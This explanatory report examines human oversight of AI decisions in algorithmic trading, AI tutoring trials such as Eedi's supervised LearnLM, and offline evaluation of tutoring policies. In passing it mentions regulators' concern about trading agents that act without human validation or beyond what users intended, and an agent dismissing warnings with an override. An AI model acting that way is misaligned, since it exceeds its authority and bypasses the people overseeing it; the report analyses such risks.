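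Warnings are less likely to work for AI agents because they rely on someone pausing to think. An agent that can click "override" could dismiss 711 messages as quickly as the trader did. A designer could make any warning stop the agent and send the decision to a person other than its user.

### Language models that trade

A conventional trading algorithm carries out a strategy people wrote, whereas a language-model agent can read news and company reports, choose a strategy and place the orders. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some American brokers are exploring agents that do all of this with varying amounts of human oversight. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says several retail brokerages have launched tools that let customers' agents trade for them. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*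 (St. Clair, 2026) describes professional traders who are more sceptical and expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while.

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran for about two weeks in October and November 2025. Six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek about 5%. The other four, from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, lost between 31% and 63%.

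The contest shows that an unsupervised agent can lose more than half its money in two weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about which model trades best. Among six equally skilled traders, the luckiest will on average finish about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. Qwen3 Max finished about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to what luck alone would produce.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 days on live prices. Models that ranked high for general chat ability didn't necessarily trade well. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested language-model strategies on two decades of past prices for more than 100 stocks. The advantages reported in earlier studies shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell, which led to heavy losses.

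That last pattern matters most for deferral because it suggests that an agent may be least reliable when mistakes cost the most. But all three tests used models that are now well out of date, and current models may behave differently.

### What regulators expect of trading agents

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The risks it lists include agents that act without human validation or go beyond what the user intended, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), says FINRA wants brokers to consider monitoring which systems and data an agent can reach, deciding how people will oversee it, logging its actions, and restricting what it can do.

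People can realistically approve a trading system's strategy and limits, and decide what happens to orders that the limits block, but they can't approve each order. Knight's router made almost 1,500 trades a second. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of its 4 million trades would have needed more than a year of continuous work.

Other regulators have concentrated on who is responsible for an agent's actions. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Britain's FCA will use existing rules that make senior managers personally accountable. According to Freshfields' (2026) summary of the FCA's Mills Review, the main change in retail finance is a shift from AI that assists people to AI that acts for them. In October, after the review, the FCA joined three other British regulators in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic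 economy* (2026), a statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In November, it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, is at an earlier stage. It held a public forum on 28 October 2026 about agents that trade for others. The agenda, reported beforehand in EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), proposed no new rule. At the forum, chairman Michael Selig asked who is accountable when software trades for its user, and gave the example of a refrigerator that invests in cryptocurrency (EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026)). Hong Kong's securities regulator plans guidance based on principles that would keep people accountable throughout,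 according to Srinivasan's *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (2026).

Making a manager accountable gives the firm a good reason to set sensible limits, but the manager still needs a way to judge when an agent should hand a decision to a person. Firms usually use past prices for this.

### Why market history is weak evidence

A backtest runs a trading rule on past prices to see how much it would have made. This is easier in one respect than the off-policy evaluation of sepsis treatments, because past prices show what any small trade would have earned, whether or not anyone made it. But a backtest of a deferral policy has to assume what a human trader would have done with a case that an agent handed over during a crash, because past prices don't show that.

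Historical price data also contains few crises. Twenty years of daily prices cover about 5,000 trading days but perhaps only five independent crises. Even if a rule for handing control to a person worked in all five, it could still fail in up to 45% of future crises, by the calculation used for Utah's prescription renewals. Recording prices every second would provide far more data without adding any crises. The same shortage affects any rule that reduces an agent's authority when prices swing sharply, such as the volatility cap in Safe Bilevel Delegation.

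Researchers often introduce survivorship bias by testing a rule on the current members of an index, which leaves out companies that went bankrupt or shrank too much to stay in. Suppose an index had 100 members ten years ago. Eighty are still there and have doubled in value, while the other 20 have lost 80%. A backtest on the survivors shows a gain of 100%, but someone who bought all 100 in equal amounts would have made 64%. A rule such as "buy more after a large fall" looks especially safe on this list, because every company on it recovered. Researchers can avoid this bias by using the index's membership as it stood on each past date.

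Backtests usually assume that the rule's own trades wouldn't have changed the price. That assumption is reasonable for a few hundred shares but badly wrong for a large order. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. The assumption is least accurate in a crisis, when there are few buyers and many programs may be selling for the same reason.

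Language models add a newer problem because their training data may describe the test period. Text from 2021 includes accounts of the March 2020 market crash and the recovery that followed, so if a researcher tests a model trained on that text by having it trade through that month, a good result could come from memory. *The Memorization Problem* (2025) found that models could recall exact economic and financial figures from before the end of their training data. Instructing the models to ignore later information didn't solve this, and neither did hiding names and dates, which the models could often infer from context.

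A fair test therefore has to use prices from after the model's training data ends. That may leave only a few months of prices, quite possibly without a crisis, and the firm has to wait for new prices again whenever it switches to a newer model.

### The best of 100 strategies with no skill

Even a clean backtest misleads if the firm tries many strategies and reports the best. Suppose a strategy's true average gain over the market is zero. Its measured average will still differ from zero by chance, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. Dividing the measured average by its standard error gives a score *z*, which roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if the test is long enough.

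One such strategy has only a 0.6% chance of scoring above 2.5. If a firm tries *N* independent strategies, the chance that all of them score below *z* is:

P(best < *z*) = Φ(*z*)^*N*

Φ(*z*) is the chance that a single strategy scores below *z*. The median best score among 100 strategies is the value of *z* that makes the right-hand side one half. Φ(*z*) must then be 0.5 to the power 1/100, or about 0.993, which gives *z* ≈ 2.46. The average best score is slightly higher, at about 2.51. So the best of 100 worthless strategies normally scores about 2.5 standard errors above zero, and it has about a 90% chance of scoring above 2, a level that many researchers would accept as good evidence for a single strategy.

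If a strategy's yearly return relative to the market typically varies by 20 percentage points, four years of data give a standard error of 20/√4 = 10 points. The best of 100 strategies with no real advantage would then appear to beat the market by about 25 points a year. With ten years of data, it would still appear to beat the market by about 16 points a year.

A firm that has tried 100 independent strategies should require a score of about 3.3 to keep the chance of a false discovery at 5%. It can apply this correction only if it has recorded every strategy it tried. The same applies to tuning a deferral policy, since a designer who tests ten confidence thresholds with each of ten volatility triggers has tried 100 policies. Many of these policies will make similar trades, so the best score will be inflated by less than 2.5, but the designer still can't treat it as the result of a single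 test.

A safer approach is to choose one policy, write it down, and test it on data that nobody has used. Each further policy tested on the same data makes the result less reliable.

### Testing the controls themselves

A firm can test a hard limit without market history by feeding a $444 billion order into a copy of its trading system and checking whether the system sends out any orders. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and not following orders from one system to the next, which can miss gaps between them. The firm needs to repeat the test after every software change, because Knight's failure and Citigroup's duplicate orders in 2021 both began with one.

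Firms can rehearse using the stop switch in the same way, and measure how long someone takes to notice a fault and stop trading. Citigroup's trader took about three minutes to cancel after seeing that something was wrong. At the average rate Knight's positions grew, three minutes would add more than $400 million of unwanted shares, so the limit that applies before anyone reacts has to be low enough for the firm to survive reaching it.

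## AI tutoring in UK classrooms: human tutors approve each message

A person can check every message in a chat between a pupil and a tutor, but not every order a trading program sends, because the chat is slower. Eedi, a British company that runs an online maths platform for schools, tested this arrangement with Google DeepMind in the summer of 2025. An AI model drafted each reply, and a human tutor approved, edited or rewrote it before the pupil saw it, so the deferral rate was 100%.

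### How the trial worked

Eedi's multiple-choice questions have one right answer and three wrong ones. Each wrong answer matches a common misconception, so a pupil's choice is a good clue to why they went wrong. The LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested three kinds of help for pupils who got the first question on a topic wrong. The trial lasted seven weeks and included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools.

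The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive pre-written hints and 74 to receive tutoring by text chat. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group needed help, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with a human tutor supervising. The same pupil could get LearnLM for one question and a human for the next, and the screen looked the same either way. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers who switched between tutoring and supervising during the same lessons.

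LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and the likely misconception. Its instructions were to ask short guiding questions and never give the answer.

### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without any edits. The figure rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Of the 926 drafts they changed, 44.3% needed a different pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood. Another 33.6% needed to be clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% needed a different tone.

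After the trial, tutors reviewed the edited drafts and found five factual errors and no harmful content. The LearnLM team gives the error rate as 0.1% of all drafts. But the review didn't cover the 2,691 unedited drafts, which would include any errors that tutors missed. The true number could therefore be higher, especially if automation bias made tutors too ready to approve.

In three of the five, LearnLM had invented or misread a detail. In one draft, it wrote "you're saying 'D) Certain'" when the pupil had chosen "Impossible". The error isn't visible from the draft alone, so the tutor had to compare it with the pupil's answer.

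### Learning on the next topic

These success rates are adjusted for how well pupils had done before the trial:

| Question answered correctly | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning, because pupils answered that question without help. Supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than human tutors, with a 95% credible interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The estimated probability that it was better at all was 93.6%. Eedi announced that the combination "outperforms" human-only support, which is too strong because the interval includes zero. The advantage over hints is much more certain, at 10.1 points (4.6 to 15.4).

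The comparison with human tutors also covers only pupils who went on to the next topic the same day, which happened after 70% of LearnLM sessions and 75% of human ones. LearnLM's score would be too high if its longer conversations left weaker pupils with no time to continue, but the gap between 70% and 75% is small enough to be due to chance.

If LearnLM's advantage is real, it may come from making pupils work through their own reasoning. Eedi's *AI in Education #7* suggests that LearnLM did this, while the human tutors tended to find the misconception and fix it quickly. Some tutors said they had picked up new questions from LearnLM, which could have improved their own sessions and reduced the measured difference.

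### What the trial can't show about AI alone

A tutor approved every LearnLM message in the trial, so the results are for the AI and the tutor together. A typical conversation had about eight drafts, and tutors would have changed two of them. If edits were spread evenly, fewer than one conversation in ten would have had no edits.

*Research Notes*, from the SCALE Initiative, a Stanford research group, concludes that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". The trial doesn't support that, because it had no group in which LearnLM wrote to pupils directly. Without a supervisor, LearnLM might have annoyed pupils with so many questions that they gave up. But some edits may have cut short useful questioning, and LearnLM might have done just as well alone.

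Results for other AI tutors are mixed. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors that ran on two prompts and little extra software produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors on video calls. The students were preparing for the GRE, a postgraduate admissions test, and were probably more motivated than a typical 14-year-old in a maths lesson. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reported in December 2026 that AI maths teaching was largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

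### The larger trial of 2026

Eedi and Google DeepMind ran a second trial in ten schools from April to July 2026. Brazão (2026) registered the design in advance in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*. Each pupil stayed in one of four groups throughout: standard videos and practice, a human tutor, a supervised AI tutor, or a supervised AI tutor with information about the pupil's past work. Tutors again reviewed every AI message, according to Eedi's *Launched*.

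The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports results for 1,179 pupils. After any kind of tutoring, pupils got a similar follow-up question right 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 43% after the standard material. The AI and human tutors did about equally well, and information about the pupil's past work made little difference. The study isn't an exact repeat of the 2025 test, in which LearnLM's apparent lead came from questions on the next topic.

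The main outcome was the score on Star Maths, a standardised test that 916 of the pupils took both before and after the study. Pupils with AI tutoring scored about the same as those with standard material, and pupils with human tutors scored slightly lower. The comparison between AI tutoring and standard material has a margin of error of roughly 0.12 standard deviations, assuming that the 916 pupils were divided among the groups as planned and that scores on the first test explained half the variation in scores on the second. A large gain from AI tutoring is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

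Pupils had only five or six hours of sessions, which may have been too few to affect scores on a broad test. In an earlier trial of the whole Eedi platform, the company found no clear effect after six months but a gain of 0.17 standard deviations after twelve. AI tutoring might follow the same pattern, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Tutor CoPilot: the AI advises and the human speaks

Under message approval, the AI drafts each message and a human tutor corrects it if needed. With Tutor CoPilot, by contrast, the tutor talks to the pupil and can ask the AI for suggested replies, then use, edit or ignore them. Its makers told Education Week (2024) that many tutors are novices who need support during a lesson as well as training beforehand.

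*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 American school pupils. Pupils whose tutors had access to the AI tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with access asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. One of the researchers worked part-time for the company that provided the tutoring.

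A distracted supervisor at Eedi clicks "approve" and sends the AI's message, whereas a distracted tutor using Tutor CoPilot writes their own. Tutor CoPilot is therefore safer if the AI is unreliable, but it does less to help one tutor look after more pupils. It also relies more on fast suggestions. In an early pilot, they took over 30 seconds to arrive, which frustrated tutors in live lessons.

### AI with and without limits on giving answers

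In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025), pupils used AI with no human checking its messages. The experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute sessions, some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version prompted to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All the classes then took a test without AI.

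| | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot limited to hints | 127% more | No difference |

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* also reports these figures. They show why success during practice is a poor measure of a tutor, since the ordinary chatbot seemed helpful until the researchers took it away.

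The limits seem to have prevented the harm, but teachers had also given the limited version correct solutions and common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot got about half the problems wrong. The ordinary chatbot's errors could therefore explain some of the lower test scores. The limited version is the closest of these cases to LearnLM without a supervisor, and pupils who used it learned no more than pupils who practised alone. GPT-4 is now very old, so a current model might do better.

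### Which harms a message check can catch

Tutors who approve each draft see the harms in that draft. Other harms develop over a whole conversation or a whole term.

| Harm | Can a check of each draft catch it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | Usually, if the tutor compares the draft with the pupil's work | A second check on some approved messages |
| Giving the answer away | Often, but several hints can add up to an answer | Reading the whole conversation, and testing pupils without help |
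| Missed distress | Only if the tutor also reads what the pupil wrote | Alerts on pupils' messages, and a teacher in the room |
| A pupil falling behind | No | Records of progress over several weeks |

The most serious gap in the evidence is whether LearnLM or the tutors overlooked pupils in distress. Eedi's audit only checked LearnLM's messages for harmful content. LearnLM was also instructed to end the session if a pupil was rude. A polite closing message would look harmless to a tutor approving drafts quickly, even if the pupil was rude because something was badly wrong. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence among more than 800 papers, and those studies had barely examined pupils' emotional and social development.

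The 2026 trial may show a harm that appears only over time. Girls with either kind of tutoring tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls without it, but tutored boys did worse, especially those with human tutors. The researchers suggest that some boys may have felt that being sent to a tutor after every mistake marked them as failures. The finding is tentative, but if it is right, an expert could have approved every message those boys received from the AI without noticing a problem, because the harm came from how often the conversations happened.

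Having a tutor approve messages also can't help pupils who never log on. In two American school districts that set aside time for an AI reading tutor, just over 60% of the assigned pupils in one and 53% in the other ever used it, according to the National Student Support Accelerator's *Study*. AI tutoring can displace other work too. In a randomised trial with 2,379 American undergraduates, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations (discussed in Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*).

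### The supervisor's workload

Tutors in the 2025 trial kept switching between supervising and tutoring, so the researchers couldn't measure how much time supervision saved. They ran a small simulation afterwards, in which six tutors played pupils and started a new conversation every minute until the tutor on the other side couldn't cope. The number of conversations a tutor can handle is:

conversations per hour = 60 × conversations at once / minutes per conversation

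| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Minutes per conversation | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Conversations per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per conversation | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Supervisors could handle 52% more conversations at once but only 16% more per hour, because each conversation took longer. The tutor's pay is almost the entire cost, and the AI costs about a third of a penny per conversation.

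At eight drafts per conversation, a tutor handling 41.2 conversations an hour would review about 330 drafts, or one every 11 seconds. The tutor would change about 84 of them. If each change took 20 seconds, that would leave less than 8 seconds to read and approve each remaining draft while following three or four pupils. These figures describe the pace at which tutors could no longer cope, so a sustainable pace would be slower and more expensive.

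Pupils in the trial's tutoring group had about 1.9 conversations a week. Approving every message for 10,000 such pupils would take about 455 tutor-hours a week, compared with 530 if the tutors did all the tutoring themselves. This supervision would cost about £1.60 per pupil a week, which is cheap compared with private tuition. The actual cost would be higher because whole classes log on at once. If 15 pupils in one class needed help at the same time, four supervisors could look after only 14 of them.

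### The case for sampling messages

Approving every message saves only about 14% of the time that tutoring without AI would take. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told The 74 that keeping expert tutors in this role is "not a scalable solution". If tutors instead reviewed a random 10% of conversations, and each review took as long as supervising does now, 10,000 pupils would need about 46 hours of review a week. Tutors could spend the 409 hours this would free each week with pupils who need a person.

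Tutors may also notice more errors if they read a sample of conversations slowly instead of approving every message. People are bad at watching for rare events, and at the rate recorded in the trial, a supervisor working at full speed would see a factual error about once in 720 drafts, or once every two hours. Sampling would also give pupils faster replies, since they wouldn't have to wait for a tutor to approve each message.

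Checking a random sample of messages gives a fair estimate of how often the AI makes mistakes, but it doesn't stop pupils from seeing them. Those 10,000 pupils would receive about 150,000 messages a week, and at the trial's rate about 200 would contain a factual error. Checking 10% of messages would catch about 20 of those, after pupils had read them. Pupils would also receive the quarter of messages that tutors would have changed. Most of the tutors' changes were to pace, clarity or tone, so a single unedited message would rarely do much harm. But a pupil who gets many of them may stop trying.

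An agreement rate of 76% would be far below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion Health before checks on prescription renewals are reduced. The comparison is a little unfair to LearnLM, because a tutor may edit a message just to shorten a question, not because the message is dangerous. A better standard for tutoring would count serious errors separately from changes of style, and would include errors that tutors approved.

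I think random sampling is a reasonable way to check pace and tone once a system has a good record, but a poor way to catch distress, because one missed case can matter a lot. Any sign of distress should bring in a person immediately. Repeated wrong answers or an unusually long conversation could also be reasons to bring someone in. For the random checks, tutors should read whole conversations instead of scattered messages, because only then can they see a pupil losing patience or a series of hints giving the answer away.

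Eedi is already moving towards less checking and plans for the AI to run independently, with a moderator who steps in when a conversation goes off track. In *Bridging the Gap*, Goel (2026) registered a trial of Eedi in 28 schools, with about 15,000 pupils planned. It runs from September 2026 to June 2027. In the trial, the AI starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a pupil asks for help. Pupils who are distressed or far behind may be among the least likely to ask.

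The trial compares year groups that use Eedi with year groups that carry on as usual, so it will show whether the whole package improves maths scores. To find out what the supervising tutor adds, Eedi would have to randomly assign pupils either to an AI with a tutor who approves every message or to the same AI with a tutor who steps in only when needed.

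## Choosing a student's next exercise: offline predictions and classroom trials

In the Eedi trials, a tutor could check each message before a pupil saw it. Tutoring software also decides which exercise a student gets next, usually without anyone checking the choice. A poor choice wastes a few minutes of practice, so researchers can predict from old records how a new policy will perform, then test the prediction by trying the policy on students. Doing the same with sepsis treatment would be far riskier.

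### Estimating what a student knows

To choose well, the software needs an estimate of what the student has already learned. A common method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which dates from the 1990s. It treats each skill as either learned or not learned, and uses the student's answers to update *p*, the probability that the student has learned it. Three other numbers describe the skill:

- *g*, the chance of guessing the right answer without having learned the skill
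- *s*, the chance of a slip, meaning a wrong answer despite having learned it
- *t*, the chance that one exercise teaches the skill to a student who lacks it

The program first updates *p* using the answer:

after a right answer: *p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

after a wrong answer: *p*′ = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the exercise:

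new *p* = *p*′ + (1 − *p*′)*t*

Suppose a student has *p* = 0.4 on a skill with *g* = 0.2, *s* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.15. A right answer gives *p*′ = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the new *p* is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79. A wrong answer would instead lower *p* from 0.4 to about 0.22. After two right answers in a row, *p* is 0.952, just above the 95% level at which many programs treat a skill as mastered and move on. If the chance of guessing were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the student would need three right answers in a row to reach that level.

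If the student keeps answering wrongly, *p* settles at about 0.17 and never reaches the threshold. The program would keep setting exercises on the same skill indefinitely, because the model assumes that each one has a 15% chance of teaching it. Researchers call this wheel-spinning, and some have built detectors that alert a teacher when it happens, which is a form of escalation. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, go further and vary the human tutor's role according to the student's needs.

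### A prediction that held: the game Refraction

Refraction is a puzzle game about fractions, in which players split laser beams to send the right amount of power to spaceships. Many players quit early. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) looked for an order of topics that would keep players in the game. After a short introduction, the program had six chances to pick the next topic from a list of seven. Some topics had to come before others, which left 560 possible orders.

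For about six weeks, the game picked topics at random from those allowed, and 11,300 players reached the first choice. Because the choices were random, the researchers knew the exact probability of each one, and there could be no hidden confounding, which was the worst problem with the sepsis records.

A new policy also had only six choices to match. If everyone had played to the end, about 20 players on average would have followed any given order, compared with 0.1 matching patients in the sepsis example. The researchers used importance sampling but credited each topic as soon as a player completed it, so a player whose first three topics matched a new policy still counted towards the estimate for those three.

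Players also change over time, for instance during school holidays, so the researchers divided the data into five consecutive periods and tested each policy on a period they hadn't used to train it.

They compared about two dozen policies offline, then ran four of them on 2,000 new players, with 500 players each:

| Policy | Result with new players |
|---|---|
| Random order | Baseline |
| Game designers' order | Slightly worse than random, but could be chance |
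| Best fixed order found offline | Somewhat better than random, but could be chance |
| Best adaptive policy found offline | 32% better than random (p = 0.002) |

The adaptive policy led by 0.38 topics per player, or about one extra level. It mostly chose between two orders, depending on how the player had done in the introduction. Players who did well seem to have moved on to halves, while the others got spatial puzzles with no new mathematics.

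All four results fell within the 95% intervals calculated offline, but those intervals were wide, so this was a fairly easy test to pass. More impressively, the offline estimates had correctly identified the best policy and indicated that the designers' order might be worse than random. The live test also avoided the problem of choosing the best of many strategies, because the researchers hadn't used the new players' data to make the choice.

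Mandel and colleagues found that models with 15 or 20 hidden states predicted unseen players' behaviour better than one with 10, but the policies based on them had lower estimated rewards. The larger models were better at predicting details that didn't matter for choosing a topic.

The main weakness is that the reward counted completed topics, not learning. Players could leave at any time, so a final test wasn't practical. Completing a topic takes some understanding, but players can get through most levels by trial and error.

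### A prediction that failed: the fractions tutor

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, used a program that taught fractions to American pupils aged about 9 to 11 and could choose from 155 activities. They collected data from more than 1,000 pupils, built a statistical model of how pupils learn, and used simulated pupils to predict how well new policies for choosing activities would work.

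In a trial with more than 300 pupils, none of the five policies produced significantly better results than the others. One reason is that the simulation gave every pupil 40 problems, but the number varied in the classroom. Pupils on the simple baseline policy completed about 48 on average because its exercises were quick, while those on the other policies completed 28 or fewer.

The simulation had also relied on a single model, which overestimated the adaptive policy. A policy designed to do well under one model will naturally look good when the same model marks it. The robust evaluation matrix instead tests every policy under several models of how pupils learn. Each row is a policy, each column is a model, and each cell is the predicted test score. Here is an invented example:

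| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Policy 1, designed using model A | 10.1 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Policy 2 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.6 |

Policy 1 looks best under model A but does worse than the baseline under the other two models. Policy 2 beats the baseline under all three, so it is the better one to try in a classroom.

The researchers then used the matrix to choose a policy for a new trial. The policy set the quickest problems first and skipped any problem whose skills the pupil had probably mastered, according to Bayesian knowledge tracing. The models predicted gains over the baseline of 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point test, and most predicted a gain of at least one point.

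In the trial of 220 pupils, the average score was 7.97 under the new policy and 8.12 under the baseline. Pupils on the new policy improved slightly more from pre-test to post-test (1.55 points against 1.32), but the difference was not significant.

The explanation seems to be an assumption the models shared. They all used problem times from past records, in which pupils had usually met the "quick" problems after plenty of practice. Those problems took much longer when they came first. The pupils in the new trial also differed from the earlier ones. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it appears if they share an assumption, and the researchers found this one only because they ran the trial.

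### When learned sequences beat reasonable baselines

The three researchers also gathered 41 experiments, from the 1960s to 2018, that compared a learned teaching policy with at least one alternative. Their published counts add up to 40:

| Result | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Learned policy beat every baseline | 21 |
| Learned policy helped only lower-performing students | 4 |
| Learned policy beat some baselines but not all | 4 |
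| No significant difference | 10 |
| A baseline beat the learned policy | 1 |

Many of the baselines behind these encouraging figures were weak. Of the experiments in which a learned policy helped all students or the weaker ones, 71% compared it only with random order or with other learned policies that had no record of success, as did 35% of the remaining experiments. The learned policy had a clear advantage in only three of the 15 classroom experiments, and had one for weaker students in another four.

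Success also depended on what the software was choosing. For flashcard tasks such as foreign vocabulary, learned policies beat every baseline in 11 of 14 experiments. Psychologists have good models of how people forget separate facts, and they know that spacing out reviews helps. When the software chose between types of activity, such as studying a solved example or attempting a problem, learned policies beat every baseline in four of ten experiments and helped weaker students in four more.

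No learned policy beat all its baselines when the topics depended on one another, as they do in most school mathematics. The effect of an exercise may then depend on everything the student has done before, so a program needs far more data to learn a good order for the exercises.

Newer methods haven't removed the difficulty. When 56 primary-school children practised reading for five weeks, those given exercises chosen by a deep reinforcement learning system improved no more than those who followed an expert's plan. Motivation fell in both groups.

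Some of the better results come from using data from one trial to plan the next. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023), researchers used records from a first experiment to compare possible policies for a second. They chose a simplified copy of the policy that the program had already learned with real students. This was cautious, since the records contained plenty of evidence about similar decisions.

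### Acting only at the moments that matter

Min Chi's group at North Carolina State University asked whether a learned policy needs to make every decision. Their program teaches probability to university students. Before each problem, it chooses whether the student studies a worked solution, solves the problem alone, or splits the steps with the program.

For each situation *s* and possible action *a*, the program estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it expects if it takes that action. The difference between the best and worst actions shows how much the decision matters:

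gap(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

A decision counts as critical if its gap is above the median in the training records. This makes about half of the recorded decisions critical by definition, so a critical decision matters more than most but may not matter much. The method also estimates the immediate effect of each action and can mark a decision as critical if that effect is large.

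*Evaluating Critical Reinforcement Learning Framework in the Field* (2021) randomly assigned 164 students to three policies and analyzed data from 115 of them. The first policy always took the action predicted to be best. The second did so only at critical moments and acted at random otherwise. The third took the action predicted to be worst at critical moments and acted at random otherwise. Researchers could not reasonably test the third policy on patients with sepsis, but it posed little risk in a homework assignment.

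Students learned significantly more, by about half a standard deviation, when the program took the best action at critical moments than when it took the worst. Taking the best action every time gave no detectable further benefit. With fewer than 40 students in each group, there could still be a further benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, but a large one is unlikely.

### Should the student choose?

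If many decisions make little difference, the program could leave them to the student, who may be more motivated when given some control. But students don't always choose well. In a 1972 experiment on German vocabulary, the psychologist Richard Atkinson found that students who chose their own words did 53% better than students given random words, while students whose words were chosen by a learned policy did 108% better than the random group.

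In *Student-Tutor Mixed-Initiative Decision-making Supported by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ju, Yang and colleagues tested a compromise in autumn 2020. Students chose how to tackle each problem, and the program overrode them only if the decision was critical and they had picked a different action from the one it preferred. It then gave a short explanation, such as "We are good on time. Try to solve this one yourself." This reverses the usual deferral policy, because the person decides by default and the AI steps in.

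The comparison group followed a plan by an instructor with more than 20 years' experience. Of 153 students, 105 were included in the analysis. The researchers measured learning with a formula that gives more weight to changes near the top of the scale:

gain = (post-test − pre-test) / √(1 − pre-test)

The average gain was 0.13 with shared control and −0.06 with the instructor's plan, a significant difference. The post-test included six harder questions, so the negative figure doesn't mean that students forgot what they knew.

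This is weaker evidence for shared control than it seems. The post-test scores themselves, 81% and 78%, did not differ significantly. Under the formula, a student who drops from 96% to 86% scores −0.5, while one who rises from 51% to 61% scores only about 0.14, so a few strong students who struggled with the harder questions could lower a group's average considerably. The trial also had no group in which the learned policy made every decision and none in which students did, so it can't show whether the benefit came from the students' freedom or from the program's choices.

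The records of who made each decision are more informative. Stronger students faced an average of 8.2 critical decisions about how to tackle a problem, and the program overrode 4.9 of them. Weaker students faced 6.1, and the program overrode 3.5. Both groups picked the program's preferred option about 41% of the time, not much more than the 33% expected from random choice among three options. Either the students were poor judges of what would help them or the program's preferences were often wrong, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

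### Methods tested on students and sepsis patients

Members of Chi's group have also developed evaluation methods for teaching and medicine, where the outcome that matters usually arrives only at the end. *HOPE* (2023) estimates how much each earlier step contributed to that outcome, and allows for records that show only part of a student's or patient's condition. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) sorts people into groups with similar characteristics and chooses a policy for each group, so it can assign a policy to a new student or patient before collecting any data on how they respond.

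Both methods were tested on a tutoring program and on sepsis treatment. The tutoring results are more convincing because the designers know how the program made its past choices and can check a prediction against a class of real students. A method that passes this test could still fail in intensive care because of hidden confounding.

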